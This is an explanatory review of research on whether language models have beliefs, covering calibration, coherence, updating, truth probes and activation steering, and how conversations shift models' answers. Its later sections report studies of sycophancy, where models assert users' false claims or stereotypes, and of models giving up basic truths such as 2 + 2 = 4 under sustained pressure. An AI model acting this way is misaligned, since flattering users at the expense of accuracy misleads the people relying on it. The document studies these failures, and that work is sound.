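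Sample frequencies are much better calibrated in base models, which have had only pre-training. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion weights and found that nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why pre-training might produce calibrated models. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of that answer slightly less likely would improve the model's predictions, and pre-training should make such an easy improvement. But this requires the network to estimate, before it produces the first word, which answer it will end up giving. They proved that a model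 is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they have only partial arguments that pre-training makes all such improvements.

The explanation predicts poor calibration when a model reasons at length, since the model often can't tell in advance what it will conclude. On maths problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were indeed underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples.

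It also predicts that post-training can spoil calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate sample conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version with further training on preferences between pairs of answers was much worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) attributes a similar effect to reinforcement learning that only rewards correct answers.

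Such rewards have this effect because a model is right most often when it always gives the most likely answer. If "Astana" has a 70% chance of being right and "Nur-Sultan" a 30% chance, a model that answers in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always answers "Astana" is right 70% of the time. But a person who is 70% sure of "Astana" would also give that answer every time. Post-training may therefore make sample frequency a poor measure of a model's credence, but this doesn't show that the model has no credence.

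Developers rarely publish calibration results for current systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included some.

Calibration bears on how good a credence is, more than on whether something is a credence at all. An overconfident person still has credences.

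### A sure loss

A person's credences in a proposition and its negation should also add up to 1. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan and, in a separate conversation, 0.4 that it is not. A trading program that treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1 if they win would buy a bet on Astana for 0.8 and a bet against it for 0.4. Only one of the bets can win, so the program would spend 1.2, get back 1 and lose 0.2 either way.

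| | Astana is the capital | Astana is not the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of both bets | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Payout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The program loses 0.2 whatever the facts are. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two numbers had added up to less than 1, the program could have lost money by selling the bets instead.

The money is lost because the model has given the same proposition two different probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6. The second follows from its confidence of 0.4 that Astana is not the capital. A user could average the two to get 0.7, but then the coherence would come from the user's arithmetic rather than from the model.

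A language model's next-word probabilities always add up to 1 after a single prompt, but nothing in the network makes its probabilities consistent across prompts. If a model is asked in separate prompts whether a claim is true and whether it is false, any tendency for its two probabilities of "yes" to add up to 1 has to come from training.

### Updating on evidence

Bayesian theory also governs how credences change. After learning evidence E, a believer's credence in a hypothesis H should become

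P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Supporting evidence should therefore raise it, opposing evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by placing different kinds of evidence before a question and asking for an answer and a confidence. These are GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions:

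| Evidence supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Supporting, with some contradictions added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70.0% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 67.5% |

Supporting evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should, but irrelevant evidence lowered it, contrary to the theory. Evidence that conflicted with the right answer lowered GPT-4o's confidence but did not reliably lower GPT-3.5's. On maths problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. In a separate test, both models were more confident when the evidence came from a more credible source or was more detailed or recent.

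One weakness of the test is that each model reported its confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. A model that accepts a false passage and switches answers may be right, by Bayesian standards, to be confident in the new one. Asking for the probability of one fixed answer before and after showing the evidence would be a cleaner test.

### Guesses and beliefs

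A student who picks an answer at random in an exam doesn't believe it, even if it turns out to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models often guess in a similar way. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some false ones after pre-training, and later training and testing reward it for guessing.

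Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If each wrong answer deducted a point, guessing would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, which is worse than abstaining. With a penalty of c points, guessing scores higher than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks so that it no longer penalises uncertainty.

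This suggests a way to tell guesses from beliefs. A guess depends on the reward for answering, so a model that is guessing should switch to "I don't know" when wrong answers are penalized heavily. If the model believes its answer, it should keep giving it and also use it in other tasks, such as planning a trip to the capital. Repeating the question is a weaker test. Random guesses will vary, but a model can also settle on one wrong answer, as some of the results from Wu and colleagues show, and we can't tell from consistency alone whether that answer is a false belief or a fixed guess.

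### How much inconsistency matters

People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to deny that models have beliefs because of inconsistencies that people share. Moore and colleagues gave some of their questions to 165 people. On related questions about controversial topics, their average inconsistency was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.12 for its base model. The larger models were also about as consistent as people across paraphrases. But people are more likely to have mixed feelings about euthanasia than about the capital of France, and Elazar and colleagues regard contradictory answers about facts as an error that humans rarely make.

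The source of the variation matters more than the amount. Imagine two models that each answer "Astana" 70% of the time across ten wordings of the question. The first gives that answer 70% of the time on every wording, so it behaves as if it had a credence of 0.7. The second always says "Astana" on seven of the wordings and never on the other three, so it has no single degree of confidence in the proposition, only a response to each wording. The two-entry block in the previous section, where a new wording cut the probability of "Astana" from 0.62 to 0.23, is an intermediate case.

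*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between paraphrases. In the example, this share would be 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It was consistently larger for Llama 2's chat version than for its base version, which suggests that post-training tied the model's answers more closely to the wording.

A model can be quite uncertain about a fact even when wording accounts for only a small share of the variation in its answers. A large share counts against belief, even if the model is usually right. The cutoff depends partly on the theory of belief, but when the share is above one half, wording accounts for more of the variation than chance does. The same model can fall above the cutoff for some facts and below it for others.

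## Whether models internally mark statements as true or false

A model whose answers change with the wording of a question might still distinguish true statements from false ones internally. Its activations when it processes "Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan" might differ in some regular way from those for "Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan". If the same difference separated true statements from false ones on every subject, the model would have something like an internal mark for truth, and representationalists would have a candidate for belief. Researchers use probes to look for such a mark.

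### How a truth probe works

Building a truth probe takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save some of its activations, often the vector for the last token in one layer.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the labels from these vectors. The classifier never receives the statements themselves.
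4. They test the classifier on new statements, preferably about topics that were absent from its training.

The usual classifier is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the saved vector, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the statement is true. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's vector lies along it. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

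*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that correctly labelled 94% of test statements as true or false from the activations in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. In later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form that a linear classifier can't separate. The overview concludes that the model determines fairly early whether a statement is true, even when it then produces a wrong answer.

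A probe's accuracy in separating true statements from false ones doesn't alone show that the model marks them as true or false. Probing finds correlations, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and a network could carry information about truth without using it, just as a tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth. Researchers can only train it on statements with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that for such statements, truth largely coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

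The classifier may also solve the task itself instead of reading the model's solution. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) includes a control for this. Its probes predicted which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would finally give to multiple-choice questions. A probe with its own attention mechanism was right 87.98% of the time, but an identical probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which suggests that the first was reading information already in the activations. A linear probe was right only 31.85% of the time, so a simple probe can miss information that is there.

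### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing a model to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes a claim. They propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If the supposed marks for truth were often wrong and the model performed just as well, calling them beliefs would explain nothing. Reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy, though it may seem a fairer standard because a model trained on falsehoods might have reasonable but false beliefs. Accuracy can't be checked on questions such as whether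 humans have free will, because nobody can supply agreed labels.

Coherence means that the marks should be consistent with one another. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its mark. The method should also work on compound statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Theories of rational belief require this consistency, and so does any sound method of measurement. A representation would fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, because we couldn't tell which mark reflected the model's belief.

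Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's marks for true and false should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. This requirement is mainly practical, because researchers most want to know what a model believes when they don't know the right answer themselves. They can trust a probe in those cases only if it carries over from subjects where they do know the answer. A model with a different mark for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, so failing uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than failing coherence.

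For a model to use its internal marks of truth and falsity, it must rely on them when it produces its output, much as people rely on their beliefs when they act. Researchers can test this by altering the model's activations. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, researchers shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it still recommends an umbrella for the same reason, it probably wasn't using the mark. The result is harder to judge in more complex cases because the right effect depends on what else the model is doing, such as whether it is lying or being honest, since true beliefs help with both.

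None of the four criteria concerns change over time, although a probe's readings can invert during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but they leave the question open until the techniques improve.

### The negation test

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements, using accuracy as their only guide, and got high scores on their own data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that these probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. The original data contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method, where guessing would score about 50%. Training the probes on other negated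 sentences didn't solve the problem.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises later work by Bürger and colleagues, which suggests one explanation is that models have two directions related to truth. One tracks truth in general, and the other is sensitive to whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

In a made-up example of how this could mislead a probe, true statements score 1 on the general direction and false ones score −1. The polarity-sensitive direction gives the same scores for affirmative statements but reverses them for negated ones. The probe gives the general direction a weight of 1 and the polarity-sensitive direction a weight of 3, and b is 0.

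| Statement | True? | General | Polarity-sensitive | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan | No | −1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Astana is not the capital of Kazakhstan | No | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Almaty is not the capital of Kazakhstan | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0.12 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. If it had been trained only on affirmative statements, nothing in the data would have favoured the general direction, because the two directions agree on those statements. The training data would then be at fault, and the network may still have a general mark for truth. The example doesn't explain why some training on negated sentences helped so little. Negations are easy to add to a data set, but it is much harder to find and remove everything else that happens to coincide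 with truth.

### Looking for consistency instead of truth

Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to give the two consistent probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. The training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term gets smaller as the lower probability approaches zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

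This is a way of searching for coherence, and it works even where nobody knows the answers. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. A probe that gives "odd" and "even" probabilities of 0.8 each has made a mistake, whatever the number is.

However, properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one statement in each pair. A probe that detects what most Westerners believe would give the popular answer a probability of 1 and the opposite answer 0, so its loss would be zero even when the popular answer is wrong. A probe that gives every false statement 1 and every true statement 0 also has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that too many properties pass this test for it to identify belief, and Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. The method also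 proved fragile, since rephrasing sentences with negations disrupted its readings.

### Evidence from more capable models

The failures with negation led Marks and Tegmark to look for representations that work across logical combinations of sentences. They also tested whether the model uses these representations. Their mass-mean probe uses the direction that points from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations along this direction, and measured the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". The shift strongly affected the model's answer. This is better evidence than any accuracy score, because it shows that the model's output depends on its activations along the probe's direction.

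Their evidence on whether models represent truth uniformly was mixed. Friedman and Duede describe them as arguing that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over between data sets. But the truth direction sometimes differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, and one of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. Probes also worked better in later layers when the statements were logically more complex. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that this is because a model may need to evaluate A and B individually before it can evaluate "A and B".

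*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it tested. It did not test whether the models use these directions, and it notes that its probes may measure something other than truth.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy and use, as their activations were highly sensitive to truth and steering those activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, which fits the finding in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) that probes on attention heads consistently outperformed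 probes on whole layers.

These results make it hard to argue that probes only pick up correlations the model doesn't use. The main weakness is the moderate score for coherence, because coherence distinguishes a belief from a response to a particular sentence. The finding on uniformity also depends on training the probes on diverse data. The evidence that models mark truth in a single way would be stronger if a direction learned only from statements about cities also worked for statements about numbers and plants.

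Many of these studies are also limited by their use of statements that researchers wrote or generated for the purpose. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that such data sets lack realism, which limits how far the findings apply to text that a model produces itself.

### Why models stand by wrong answers

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract wrong answers that conflict with what they say elsewhere. For example, a model may answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind, put each one after the original question as the model's own reply, and let the model continue writing. They counted a continuation as a retraction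 if the model immediately acknowledged the mistake, even if it didn't then give the right answer.

They used two sets of questions. One asked for people with a given profession and birthplace, and the other asked for the celebrity child of a little-known parent, which is the direction that models find difficult because of the reversal curse. Retractions were rare on both:

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, profession and birthplace | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity children |
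|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong 77% to 99% of the time. So they could recognise these mistakes and retract answers, but they rarely did both together.

When a model stands by a wrong answer, its activations might register the mistake without affecting what it writes, or they might mark the answer as correct. To test this, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers from three general question sets, then applied them to the activations just after the model's own answer. The probes' outputs were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct but a much better guide to whether the model would retract it. In most cases where the model stood by a wrong answer, its activations seem to have marked the answer as correct.

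Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure the model's momentary belief. The probes were trained to detect correct answers and fail at that, but they predict retraction even though nothing in their training concerned it. Dismissing them as bad probes doesn't explain this success. The model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction, so the probes weren't just measuring hesitation.

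They then tested whether the signal causes retraction. They subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers, h⁻, from the average for correct ones, h⁺, and used the difference to steer the model:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

h′ = h ± αv

The intervention applies only at the last token of the answer, and α sets its strength. Subtracting the vector, so that the answer looked wrong, made the models retract more than 70% of their answers. Adding it reduced retractions to almost none.

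Steering didn't make the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In one test, Llama steered towards doubt retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but about half the answers it retracted were right. Since about half the answers in the set were right, it was retracting almost everything. The signal controls whether the model retracts an answer, and changing it artificially makes the model retract right and wrong answers alike.

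Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. On the questions about birthplaces, Llama stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time. Steering towards doubt reduced this to 0.2%, and the model went on to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, to keep the model from stopping, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 25.8% to 57.4%. Some of its apparent conviction therefore came from stopping early. But the added word did not help on the questions about celebrities' children, and steering had a further effect even with "is" added.

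This further effect runs mainly through attention. Yang and Jia copied two parts of a steered model's attention, one at a time, into an unsteered model. On the birthplace questions, copying the information that attention takes from earlier tokens reproduced the whole effect, while copying the weights it gives those tokens did little. Steering seems to change how later steps represent the answer more than how much they attend to it.

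Training can make the momentary signal more accurate. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to say whether its answers were correct, it retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions and 90.3% on the celebrity questions, and at least 78% of its retractions were justified. The original probes tracked correctness more closely than before, and the original steering vectors still worked, which suggests that the training improved an existing mechanism.

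In people, an occurrent belief is usually a dispositional belief that has come to mind. In these experiments the two differ, because the model can retrieve Clinton's real birthplace from its weights when asked, but its activations mark an answer that conflicts with that fact as correct. People make similar slips, but they usually notice them when the relevant fact comes to mind. The mismatch makes it hard to attribute to the model a single belief about where Clinton was born.

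The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, although the probing results also held for a Llama model with 70 billion. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often stop to correct their own mistakes. The low retraction rates may therefore not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

### Competing answers during reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes on models that reason before predicting future events and found that their activations already contained a distribution over possible answers. Handling questions differently depending on how spread out this distribution was reduced the generated text by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy. At least in these cases, much of the written reasoning wasn't needed to reach the answer.

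In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked two competing answers throughout a model's reasoning. They were testing for one of several possible indicators of consciousness, that a system acts on beliefs it forms and monitors, but did not claim to test for consciousness itself. In one task, the prompt attributed a false claim to a source, for example that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. The model then had to name the manufacturer, which is Nissan. The team used only questions the model got right without the false claim.

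To measure how strongly an answer was present, they took an activation vector from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Nissan, the vector scored 1 for Nissan, and otherwise 0. They called the average score the belief's dominance:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

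Here |g| is the number of tokens in the reasoning g, L is the number of layers, and ψ is the score of the vector at token i and layer l for the answer b. Suppose the reasoning has 100 tokens and the model has 80 layers, which makes 8,000 vectors. If 2,400 of them produce a mention of Nissan and 1,600 a mention of Fiat, the dominance scores are 0.3 for Nissan and 0.2 for Fiat, a difference of 0.1 in Nissan's favour.

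In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, changes to the prompt, such as citing an anonymous Reddit post instead of an encyclopaedia, systematically changed the balance between the two answers, and this balance predicted the model's final choice. Amplifying one of the answers in the activations steered the final choice in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. The models could also learn from examples to report which answer was dominant, often with accuracy well above chance.

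There is good evidence that the model uses these representations, but "belief" means something weaker here than in the work on truth probes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input, so a representation of Fiat counts even if the model doesn't represent the claim that Fiat makes the car. Fiat could even be prominent because the model is rejecting that claim. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem, and the researchers also ran a control in which the prompt mentioned the wrong answer without asserting it. But dominance measures how strongly the model represents an answer, which it can do without marking the answer as true.

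### Whether to look inside or at behaviour

Researchers now use probes to check, for example, whether a model treats a fact implanted in its weights as true, so it matters whether a probe's results are good evidence of belief. Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to provide such evidence unless researchers ground them in studies of behaviour. One problem is that researchers choose in advance which concepts a probe tests for. In work on a model trained on the board game Othello, describing the board by colour gave very different results from describing it by whose turn it was. Labels for "true" might also give different results from labels for "widely believed by experts".

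Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe can't distinguish belief from similar attitudes. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a treasurer may budget for the year as though a grant will be refused while believing it will probably be approved. Accepted claims guide action, occur on every subject and have to be fairly consistent, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet all four criteria. Philosophers tell belief and acceptance apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what a person accepts also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe models in many different settings, with probes as one tool among others.

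One reason to look inside a language model is that its behaviour provides little evidence of what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. However, researchers can read all of a model's activations, change them and rerun the same prompt, which they can't do with people. Looking inside may also reveal what a model's explanations conceal. For example, a model that screens job applicants could reject someone because of race but give a respectable reason.

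The work on retraction is probably the best reply to the objection. A model that stands by a wrong answer behaves the same way whether its activations mark the answer as correct or register a mistake that it doesn't mention. Yang and Jia found evidence for one explanation over the other by reading and steering the activations. But they also needed to observe behaviour, because without the retractions they would have had only a probe that was bad at detecting correct answers.

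Behavioural evidence is also less limited now that many models make decisions over long tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's hidden belief from its responses to several prompts. The study applied this method to screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It concluded that, at least in such settings, "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. That is enough for an interpretationist, but a representationalist would still want to know what inside the model produces this behaviour.

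Acceptance remains a problem for both approaches, but researchers could combine them to test for it. They could ask a model the same question with the same evidence, once as a quiz and once as part of a medical decision, and compare its answers with the probe's readings. The reading would look like belief if it stayed the same when higher stakes changed the answer, and more like acceptance if it changed with the stakes.

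## How a conversation changes what a model says and represents

A model that has named Astana as Kazakhstan's capital may name another city twenty exchanges later, even though its weights haven't changed. It computes each new word from all the earlier ones, so the exchanges in between can change its answer, much as a new wording did in the two-entry block.

The model's own replies have this effect too. If it concedes in its third reply that the capital may have changed its name, that concession becomes part of the input for the fourth reply, just as the user's messages do. This can change the model's answer and how it represents that answer for the rest of the conversation.

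### Positions before and after a debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked again. They recorded which of two opposed positions the model chose, and which tool it used in a task where the choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

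In some tasks, a second model spent ten rounds trying to change the first model's position, through debate or one-sided persuasion. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions. In other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own web research, without anyone trying to persuade it, and then answered survey questions on topics like gun control.

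The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of tool choices that changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that used relevant information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
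| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5's 54.7% after debate and 1.7% after research aren't directly comparable, because the debates and the research covered different questions. Models also already disagreed about the safety requests, which some accepted and others refused. Research added less text to the context too, because the software mostly collected short excerpts and summaries.

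None of the questions were about plain facts, such as the name of a capital. A thoughtful person might well change their mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument, and some of the models' answers may have changed by chance. But two results suggest that the models weren't simply responding to good reasons. Citing the support of high-status people changed 42.2% of DeepSeek V3.1's stated positions, more than relevant information did. And when Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question in a set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position just as often as before, though DeepSeek V3.1 did so less often. The method can also miss an argument that bears on a question without mentioning its subject, because it picked sentences by similarity of meaning.

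The changes in tool choice matter because they show that a conversation can affect what the model does as well as what it says about itself. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

### When the marks for true and false change places

A conversation can also change how a model internally represents an answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions with the answers already filled in. They trained probes to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones using the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

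Their first probe scored false answers as factual when a prompt told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The team therefore added examples with this prompt to the probe's training data, so that the new probe had to track the truth even when the expected answer was false.

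They summarised the probe's readings with a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, it adds −2. A negative margin means the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall than the true ones.

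The team then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way:

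| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are the more telling, because philosophers disagree about some of the questions on consciousness.

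The form of the text mattered as well as its subject. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed Gemma's representations, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them much less than the conversation on that topic had. In a scripted argument between two language models, the representations swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs need not have changed.

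A negative margin could mean that Gemma now represents the false answers as true, or that the probe's direction no longer measures truth for that topic. Readings on general facts stayed steady, so the direction hadn't stopped working altogether, but it could still have failed on that topic. The probe also reads activations after the answer is in place, so the experiment can't show that these activations cause the answer. The study covered only a few conversations. A 12-billion-weight version of Gemma behaved similarly, but the 4-billion-weight version changed little.

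### Sycophancy in recent models

Users often push a model towards their own opinions without meaning to. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model says what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings can encourage this.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who was sure of something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user made a new argument in each message, for up to 25 turns. A conversation counted as a collapse if the model being tested asserted the false claim in its own voice, without conditions. The researchers ran the same test with stereotypes about groups of people.

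| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position at first. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, including its own, but a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample. The collapses are probably not due to chance, since DeepSeek's rate stayed between 91% and 93% at four levels of randomness. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them to, but don't give them comparable training to stand by facts.

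Few real users argue like this for 25 turns. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary conversations, in which a simulated user sends five messages about matters such as a work dispute or a family quarrel. They counted agreement with false claims, unearned praise and one-sided advice as failures. They tested eight models, including several from August and September 2026. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply.

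Sycophancy also affects agents, which often work in loops that prompt them to reconsider and refine their answers. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), such loops raised sycophancy by an average of 12.8 percentage points across six models and lowered accuracy by 6.3.

### Elementary claims under sustained challenge

Some beliefs should be harder to dislodge than others. Learning that a friend has left Germany changes few other beliefs, but giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would affect every belief that depends on counting. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared beliefs to a web, in which the central ones have the most connections. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some certainties are not open to ordinary doubt, because they help determine what counts as evidence.

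Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect commitments of this kind. They chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the claim about Madrid as the least central. Over up to 20 turns, they appealed to the model's relationship with the user, questioned whether a language model can know anything, and exploited the model's earlier concessions. They never offered evidence against the claim. If the claim were central for the model, the model should have kept it and rejected the argument, even without a good reply.

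Every model gave up its claim on some path. The eight models of October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. The eight successors of February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, generally lasted longer. Some of them rejected the appeals that had worked on the earlier models and gave up the claim only in response to sceptical arguments or criticism of how they were arguing. Before giving it up, no model tried keeping the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

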